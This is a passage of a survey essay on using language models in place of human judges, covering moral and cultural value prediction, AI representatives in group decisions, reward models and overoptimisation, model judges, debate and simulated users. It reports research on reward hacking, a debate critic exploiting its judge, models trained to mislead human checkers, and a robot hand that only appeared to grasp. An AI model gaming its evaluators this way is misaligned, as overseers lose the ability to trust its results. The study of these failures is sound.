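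The models and the human participants made very different decisions. Of the participants, 67.6% gave the kidney to the other patient, 3.2% gave it to the patient with the harmful habit, and the rest left it to chance. Models with extended reasoning chose the other patient only 9.4% of the time, and models without it 24.7%. Nearly all the model configurations usually left it to chance. The models also rated deciding on the basis of past behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 versus 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7).

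Extended reasoning widened the mismatch. It raised most models' ratings of responsibility, bringing them closer to people's, but did not bring their decisions any closer. When Hosseini and colleagues read the reasoning of models that rated the patient highly responsible and still chose at random, most had acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside for fairness. Companies' training against answers that look discriminatory may have encouraged this, although Hosseini and colleagues doubt that it explains the whole pattern.

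When the patient had no access to information about the risks, people's answers hardly changed, but nearly every model configuration assigned much less responsibility and fault. A researcher who had validated the models only on the question about behaviour would have seen almost no error and then badly mispredicted the allocation.

The human decisions were hypothetical too, since no kidneys were allocated in the study. A real transplant committee, which must follow rules and answer to families, might choose differently from both the participants and the models. The participants were also mostly Western and educated. The models' failure to predict their choices does not show that either group chose wrongly. Many people think everyone should have an equal chance of treatment, and Hosseini and colleagues take no side on the question.

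### Whose values the models match

An average moral judgement depends on whose answers are averaged. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They put the questions to a model from Anthropic and compared the probability it gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose that option. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

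Telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's overall, but it also produced stereotypes. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave this answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when answering as a Russian, so the error grew from 30 points to 43. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of that language's speakers.

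In the same year, *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared an OpenAI model's answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The further a country's culture was from that of the United States, the more weakly the model's answers correlated with the country's average answers. Cultural distance and the strength of this match had a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 countries with data on both.

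Both studies used early models from American companies, so the skew might have come from where the models were made. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested this with ten Chinese and ten American models. All of them answered two surveys of moral values more like Americans than like Chinese people. Neither prompting in Chinese nor giving the model a Chinese persona reduced the skew much. On one survey the Chinese models leaned less towards American answers, but the difference was only about a tenth of the overall lean.

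Newer models know more about other countries, but *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) found that they still predict cultural differences poorly. The study used ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who had judged how appropriate 15 kinds of behaviour, such as laughing, flirting or reading a newspaper, were in each of ten situations. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, estimated the average rating in every society. They were forecasting public opinion rather than role-playing respondents, and forecasting is often more accurate.

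On average, the estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. The models were poor at identifying which societies were more accepting of a given behaviour, with an average correlation between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. Prompting in local languages improved the estimates modestly. Participants in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, but no model reproduced the difference, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

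Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. These ratings closely resembled the models' own estimates for the United States, but they were not especially close to Americans' actual ratings. Depending on the model, the actual ratings from between 3 and 23 other societies were closer. Saying that a language model has American values is therefore too simple, and researchers who study Americans still need to check its answers.

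The distortion also varies with the topic, so no single correction will remove it. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, questioned GPT-4o-mini in the languages of many countries. Its answers condemned tax cheating and bribery to almost the same degree across countries, but its answers about political violence varied more between countries than people's did.

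A developer may not want a model that closely matches a population. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compared five models' survey answers with national opinion and with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. A model could match a country's majority and still conflict with a right in one of these documents. Survey data can be used to measure how well the model predicts the majority, but not to determine whether majority opinion or these rights should take priority.

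### Letting models speak for people in collective decisions

Some researchers want to use predicted values to help groups make decisions. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduces a process that turns many free-text opinions into a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the participants. A language model drafts candidate statements and predicts how each participant would rate them. With 100 participants and a list of five statements, the process picks a statement that the model predicts 20 people would rate highly, sets those people aside, and repeats with the rest.

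Fish and colleagues prove that the result is fair in the following sense. The process matches each person with one of the five statements. If a group of 20 people would all rate some other statement at 5 or higher, at least one of them must already be matched with a statement they rate at 5 or higher, so the process can't leave out the whole group. The proof assumes that the model predicts every rating perfectly and always finds the best possible statement.

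The researchers tested GPT-4o's predictions on 100 Americans who had described their views on abortion and rated five example statements. When the researchers hid one of a person's ratings, the model's prediction of it was off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, the model correctly predicted which was higher 86.7% of the time.

Fish and colleagues then generated five new statements and showed them to another 100 people. They matched each statement with 20 of these people, using their ratings to find the best overall fit. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 for a list that GPT-4o wrote in a single step. This is good evidence that the five statements suited Americans in general. But the first 100 people, whose opinions produced the statements, never rated them, so the trial did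 not test whether the model had represented their views accurately.

The original proof no longer holds when predictions are imperfect. A follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives a weaker guarantee that declines gradually as the errors grow. Applying it requires a limit on the error for every person and every statement, which an average error of 0.93 doesn't provide. A model could be very accurate for 95 people and very inaccurate for another five. Boehmer and colleagues tested their version on existing drug reviews and comments from an online discussion, without recruiting new participants.

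Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained models to take a person's place in a discussion. Their data came from groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a statement for the group, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned models to write only the criticisms, using the opinion each participant had written and other details.

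Jarrett and colleagues argue that a digital representative need not copy a person's words, as long as the group reaches an equally good outcome for its members. The fine-tuned models did well by this standard, and outcomes were little or no worse even when the models' criticism replaced everyone's. But other models scored the outcomes, and no participant said whether the revised statement was acceptable.

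The standard can also hide a failure to represent someone. The mediator tended to disregard unusual criticism, so replacing one person's contribution often changed little, whatever the substitute wrote. In one example, a participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad, but the smaller fine-tuned model agreed with the draft. If the mediator would have disregarded the worry anyway, the standard would count the model's response as adequate representation.

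### Participation and consent

Better predictions would not answer every objection to these proposals. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) accept that technical progress may overcome problems such as invented answers and poorly represented minorities. Their deeper objection is that simulation removes the power people have as participants. A participant can refuse a question, withdraw, complain to a regulator or tell a journalist that a study is unethical. Replacing participants with a model transfers that power to whoever runs it. They find this especially troubling when researchers simulate groups that have historically been excluded from research or exploited by it.

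Defenders can reply that citizens already let representatives speak for them, though voters choose those representatives and can remove them. They can also reply that participation is limited without a model, because nobody can read and rate every statement a group might adopt. Fish and colleagues' process starts with what participants write, and for important decisions they suggest a final check by the participants. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the model's list, and would reject the list if it had left out a large enough share of them.

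Jarrett and colleagues defend a narrower use. They want to use digital representatives to test ways of running a discussion, not to replace people who are accountable for a decision, and they say real people must evaluate the simulation's results. Agnew and colleagues' objection is weaker against this use because the people affected still take part in the real discussion.

The objection is strongest when a simulated answer would bind someone. Correctly predicting that a neighbour would lend her car does not give anyone permission to take it. Likewise, a government could learn what its citizens want from a perfectly accurate simulation of a vote, but the citizens would not have authorised anything. Some people may be happy to have a model represent them, and Agnew and colleagues propose asking them first.

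### Values after reflection

The most ambitious proposals would have an AI act on values that nobody has yet expressed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He gives the example of someone who picks box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky's AI would act only where humanity's extrapolated wishes agree.

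Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suggested a more formal version in a 2012 essay on indirect normativity. It starts with enough data about one person's brain and behaviour to define a mathematical model of that person. In an imaginary setting, the modelled person then has almost unlimited time and computing power to work out how an AI should rank possible outcomes. The AI would adopt this ranking as its goal. It would have to estimate the ranking, but would not have to run the whole process.

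Both proposals use a stand-in fitted to real people to predict how people would answer in conditions that no one has experienced. No reflective answers exist to check it against, so the only available evidence is its agreement with present judgements. That evidence is least informative about the cases that matter most, where reflection would change people's answers. If 10 of 100 moral questions are like this, a stand-in that predicts all 100 present answers perfectly will be wrong about exactly those 10.

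The same problem arises with correlations. If a model's ratings correlate with present judgements at *r*, and present judgements correlate with reflective ones at *s*, the correlation between the model and the reflective judgements can be anywhere in the range

*rs* ± √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *s*²))

If *r* is 0.95, as Dillion and colleagues found, the range is 0.57 to 0.95 when *s* is 0.8, and 0.20 to 0.75 when *s* is 0.5. Nobody knows *s*, because measuring it would require the missing reflective judgements.

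In the kidney study, the models disagreed with people, preferring to allocate the kidney at random even after extended reasoning. People might come to agree if they thought about fairness for long enough, or the models might have been repeating a principle from their training. People's present answers don't show which explanation is right. Researchers could give participants the main arguments on both sides, allow them a week to think, and ask again. If most switched to random allocation, the models would have correctly predicted the result of at least a small amount of reflection.

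Experiments like this would be better evidence than agreement on present judgements, because they test whether a model can predict a change of mind. But the model must not also supply the arguments. Schröder and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning as slightly better than that of an expert ethicist. If people reflect with the help of a model this persuasive, they may reach the judgements it predicted because its arguments persuaded them.

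Success over a week would still be weak evidence about a lifetime of reflection, let alone the far longer process Christiano imagined. This is the extrapolator's circle again, but here researchers can't sample even a few of the missing answers. People might also reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they heard first, so there might be no single reflective answer to predict.

Yudkowsky's proposal allows for such disagreement by having the AI hold back where people's extrapolated wishes conflict. But the AI would first have to predict the conflict, and current models tend to underestimate even the disagreements that surveys can measure. An AI that relied on such a model could predict agreement among people who would still disagree after reflection.

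## Models in place of human judges in AI training

Companies already train AI systems on predicted human judgements, usually predictions of which of two answers a person would prefer. People can compare only a tiny fraction of the answers a language model writes during training, so a second network, called a reward model, learns from their comparisons and scores the rest.

### From human choices to a score

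At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people posts from the website Reddit with two summaries of each and asked which summary was better. They then took a language model, gave it a single number *r* as its output, and trained it to predict the choices with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

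If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Training minimises the average of −ln *P* over the choices people made, the same measure Binz and colleagues used to score Centaur.

The larger of two reward models matched people's choices between summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, although it had been trained only on Reddit posts. People agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. But the model was biased towards longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, while the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

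Stiennon and colleagues next had a language model write summaries, scored them with the reward model, and adjusted the language model to raise its scores. People never saw most of these summaries, so the reward model stood in for the human judges.

### What training adds

Training favours whatever scores highest, including answers that the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Suppose 1% of a language model's answers contain a needless apology, and the reward model scores these above all others but ranks the rest perfectly. A check on random answers would find almost nothing wrong.

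Suppose the system writes 100 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*n* sampling. The chance that at least one answer contains the apology, and is therefore kept, is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. With 1,000 answers, it is almost certain. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring answers more common.

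Stiennon and colleagues optimised language models to different degrees against an early reward model, then asked people to compare the resulting summaries with ones written by humans. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but more made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and they commonly guard against it by penalising the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

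### Overoptimisation measured without people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how answer quality declines when a language model is optimised too far against a reward model. Measuring this precisely with human judges would have taken a very large number of comparisons, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of the pairs, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

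They measured how far a language model had moved by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between its new and original answers. (KL divergence is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ.) With the original model's average score set to zero, the gold score followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

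Here α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. For best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. Choosing from more lowers the gold score on average, even though the proxy score keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-*n* curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels reduced overoptimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

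The experiments used language models from the GPT-3 series, so the values of α and β are out of date. A more lasting limitation is that the curves show how well a small network imitates a larger one rather than human judges. The two networks may share faults that people would notice, and the gold model labelled pairs without the inconsistency of real raters. Both differences could make overoptimisation look milder than it would be with people.

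The curve's general shape reappeared when people supplied the labels and judged the results. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, measured how often people preferred a trained model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. As the reward model's score rose, this win rate first rose, then fell.

Evidence for the exact formulas still comes mainly from stand-ins. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, but it used GPT-4 as the judge. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies used synthetic judges because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow training. Its own "realistic" test used GPT-4o in place of people.

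### Language models as raters

Developers can also replace the people who make the original comparisons. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model chooses between the two answers, and a reward model learns from its choices. The trained system is two steps away from human judgement, because its reward model imitates a model that imitates people.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared training on AI feedback with training on human feedback and had people judge the resulting systems. People preferred summaries from the system trained on AI feedback to those from a baseline trained on neither 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the system trained on human feedback. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. People rated 88% of replies harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback, and 64% for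 the baseline. AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

This is stronger evidence than agreement between labels, because it also covers the effects of training. But the models were small by current standards, and an ordinary reader can judge a short summary. The result may not extend to work that raters find hard to check.

Dubois and colleagues used simulated annotators to help researchers develop training methods cheaply. These agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). A single GPT-4 prompt did equally well, but its choices were far more consistent than people's. When that prompt was used both to label the training data and to judge the results, overoptimisation did not appear. A researcher relying on it would have concluded that training could safely continue much longer than it could with human raters.

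To reproduce the decline, Dubois and colleagues mixed 13 simulated annotators and reversed a quarter of their choices at random. The mixture also ranked training methods almost exactly as the human data did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. However, it produced a worse system when they used it for training directly:

| Source of training labels | Win rate judged by people |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
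| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Mixture of noisy annotators | 43% |
| None (starting model) | 44% |

Noise made the model annotators more like human raters, but it also made their labels worse for training. Researchers need the noise to study how training on human choices goes wrong, but it isn't needed by a developer who wants good answers.

Model judges also have biases. Lee and colleagues found that the order of two answers affected which one the model chose, especially for smaller models, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Other studies have found that models favour their own writing. A preference for longer answers is harder to call a bias because people often share it. Answers roughly doubled in length after training in AlpacaFarm.

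### Agreement in 2025 and 2026

When the question is clear, recent model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model and six people decided whether a reply broke a stated rule. The model agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a similar result for judging proposed scientific laws on three well-defined criteria. Agreement between the model judges and five experts (chance-corrected κ) was 0.77 to 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts.

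A model can agree with a person about as well as two people agree with each other and still make different mistakes. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) had a model and two people sort chatbots' responses to disagreement into four categories. The κ was 0.52 between model and person and 0.54 between the two people, which suggests that the categories were hard to apply. But on the responses where both people agreed, the model chose their category only 44.9% of the time. When the researchers merged the categories into two, the figure rose to 85.2%.

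Models may mostly agree with one another even where people disagree. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared how three models and three people rated legal reasoning about human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet each model's scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.16 to 0.33. The noise ceiling partly explains these low correlations. If people's ratings are as unreliable as 0.09 suggests, even a perfect predictor of average opinion would correlate with a three-person average at only about 0.5. Still, agreement among three models is much weaker evidence than agreement among three people, because the models may share a bias.

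A model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another by giving the majority's answer. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave exactly the same score as one rater 80% of the time and the other 62% of the time, while the two raters matched each other 56% of the time. Similarly, a digital twin can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them.

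When a model judge sides with the majority too often, the training data exaggerate how strongly people prefer one answer. If 60% of people prefer answer A, the reward model's formula gives a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If a model judge picks A 95% of the time, the difference becomes ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94, about seven times as large. Letting the judge express doubt may help. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that models chose "hard to say" more often on questions that divided three human annotators. But a judge's uncertainty does not show who disagrees or why, and it remains unclear whose values the judge matches.

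### Small models in place of supervisors

Safety researchers use stand-ins to study a situation that does not fully exist yet, in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In research on weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, a small model takes the place of the human supervisor. Researchers train a larger model on the small model's labels to see whether the larger model can outperform the small one.

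The experiment assumes that a small model's mistakes resemble those people would make when supervising a superhuman system, but they might not. A small model may make scattered errors that a larger one can easily ignore, while people may share a misconception that the larger model learns to repeat. The experiment can't test this assumption because no person supervises the larger model.

In debate, another proposed method of supervision, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a version of this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). The problems had known answers, which they used only to measure accuracy. A fixed, weaker model judged the solutions. When it judged them without a debate, the trained model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy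 fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to also play a critic, which earned rewards by persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training that rewarded correct answers directly peaked at 77.3%. But the critic exploited the judge too. Without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem.

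All the judges in that study were models. Whether people respond to debate in the same way is a question that Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested directly. People and models chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again:

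| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The models started with much higher scores, probably because their training data contained the facts. So Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about each topic, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by about 10 points but left Claude Sonnet 4's almost unchanged. A researcher who used one model in place of people could have found that debate helps, has no effect or does harm, depending on the model.

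A model can judge more accurately than people, which makes it a poor stand-in for them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models given the backgrounds and beliefs of human participants judged claims about COVID-19 with 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people. This may be a reason to use models as judges, but an experiment that used them in place of people would overestimate how well people can supervise.

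Trials with people have not settled whether such methods are worth using. Carro and colleagues found no improvement when a single AI argued for an assigned answer that might be wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a more demanding baseline, a person who can freely consult a strong model that is trying to help. In two studies with human judges, it found no overall advantage over this baseline, although it tested only simple methods on questions with two possible answers.

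### Simulated users

Developers also have language models play the user when they test AI agents, because recruiting people for every test is expensive. For example, a model might play a customer who needs the agent's help to return a purchase. Developers who rely on such a test assume that the agent would behave much the same with a real customer.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared how 31 simulated users and 451 people worked with the same agent on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. Many also rated the agent more generously than people did. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending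 on which model played the user. Simulated users matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well.

The usual checks on simulated users can miss a serious bias. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered simulated users so that they gave one agent more favourable feedback than the others. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but three sets of tests for such simulators failed to detect it.

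These results come from everyday tasks, not safety tests, where overly cooperative simulated users could be a bigger problem. If an agent gives dangerous help only after a user has argued with it for several turns, a simulated user that seldom argues may never trigger the failure. Developers can instruct the simulated user to be more persistent, but they need records of real conversations to know whether it persists as real users do.

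### What fresh human data can repair

When researchers use a stand-in to measure something once, the answers it judges stay the same. People can judge a random sample of those answers, and calibration can correct the estimate. Training changes the answers, so a sample taken beforehand soon stops representing them. In the apology example, about 4 of 400 random answers contain the fault before selection, but about 250 of 400 do after the system has chosen the best of 100 each time. People who judge the new answers will easily notice the fault, and their choices can train a better reward model.

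Gao and colleagues estimated that if developers divide reinforcement learning into *k* equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons at each, the final gold score rises by β*d* ln *k*. Going from one stage to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. They assumed that α and β stay the same at every stage but did not test this. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated updates, but used another reward model in place of people to supply the labels.

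Repeated updates do not remove errors caused by random noise in the scores. If a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, the highest scores will partly reflect luck. When quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in score is, on average, a gain in quality. Developers can reduce this noise with more comparisons or a larger reward model, but they cannot eliminate it.

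Fresh judgements also can't correct the judges' own mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check answers about a long story, or ten minutes to check a computer program. After training against a reward model or similar substitute for human ratings, the language models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often and accepted more of the wrong answers.

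The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found serious faults in the original study's set-up. The software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model had not received the stories at all. When the critics corrected these and other faults in one of the three experiments, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation. The original study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but it illustrates what can happen when a reward model cannot check an answer. People would face the same difficulty in supervising a system that knows much more than they do.

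Gao and colleagues mention a simpler case from 2017, in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. More people judging from the same view would probably have approved too. The judges needed a view that showed whether the hand was touching the ball.
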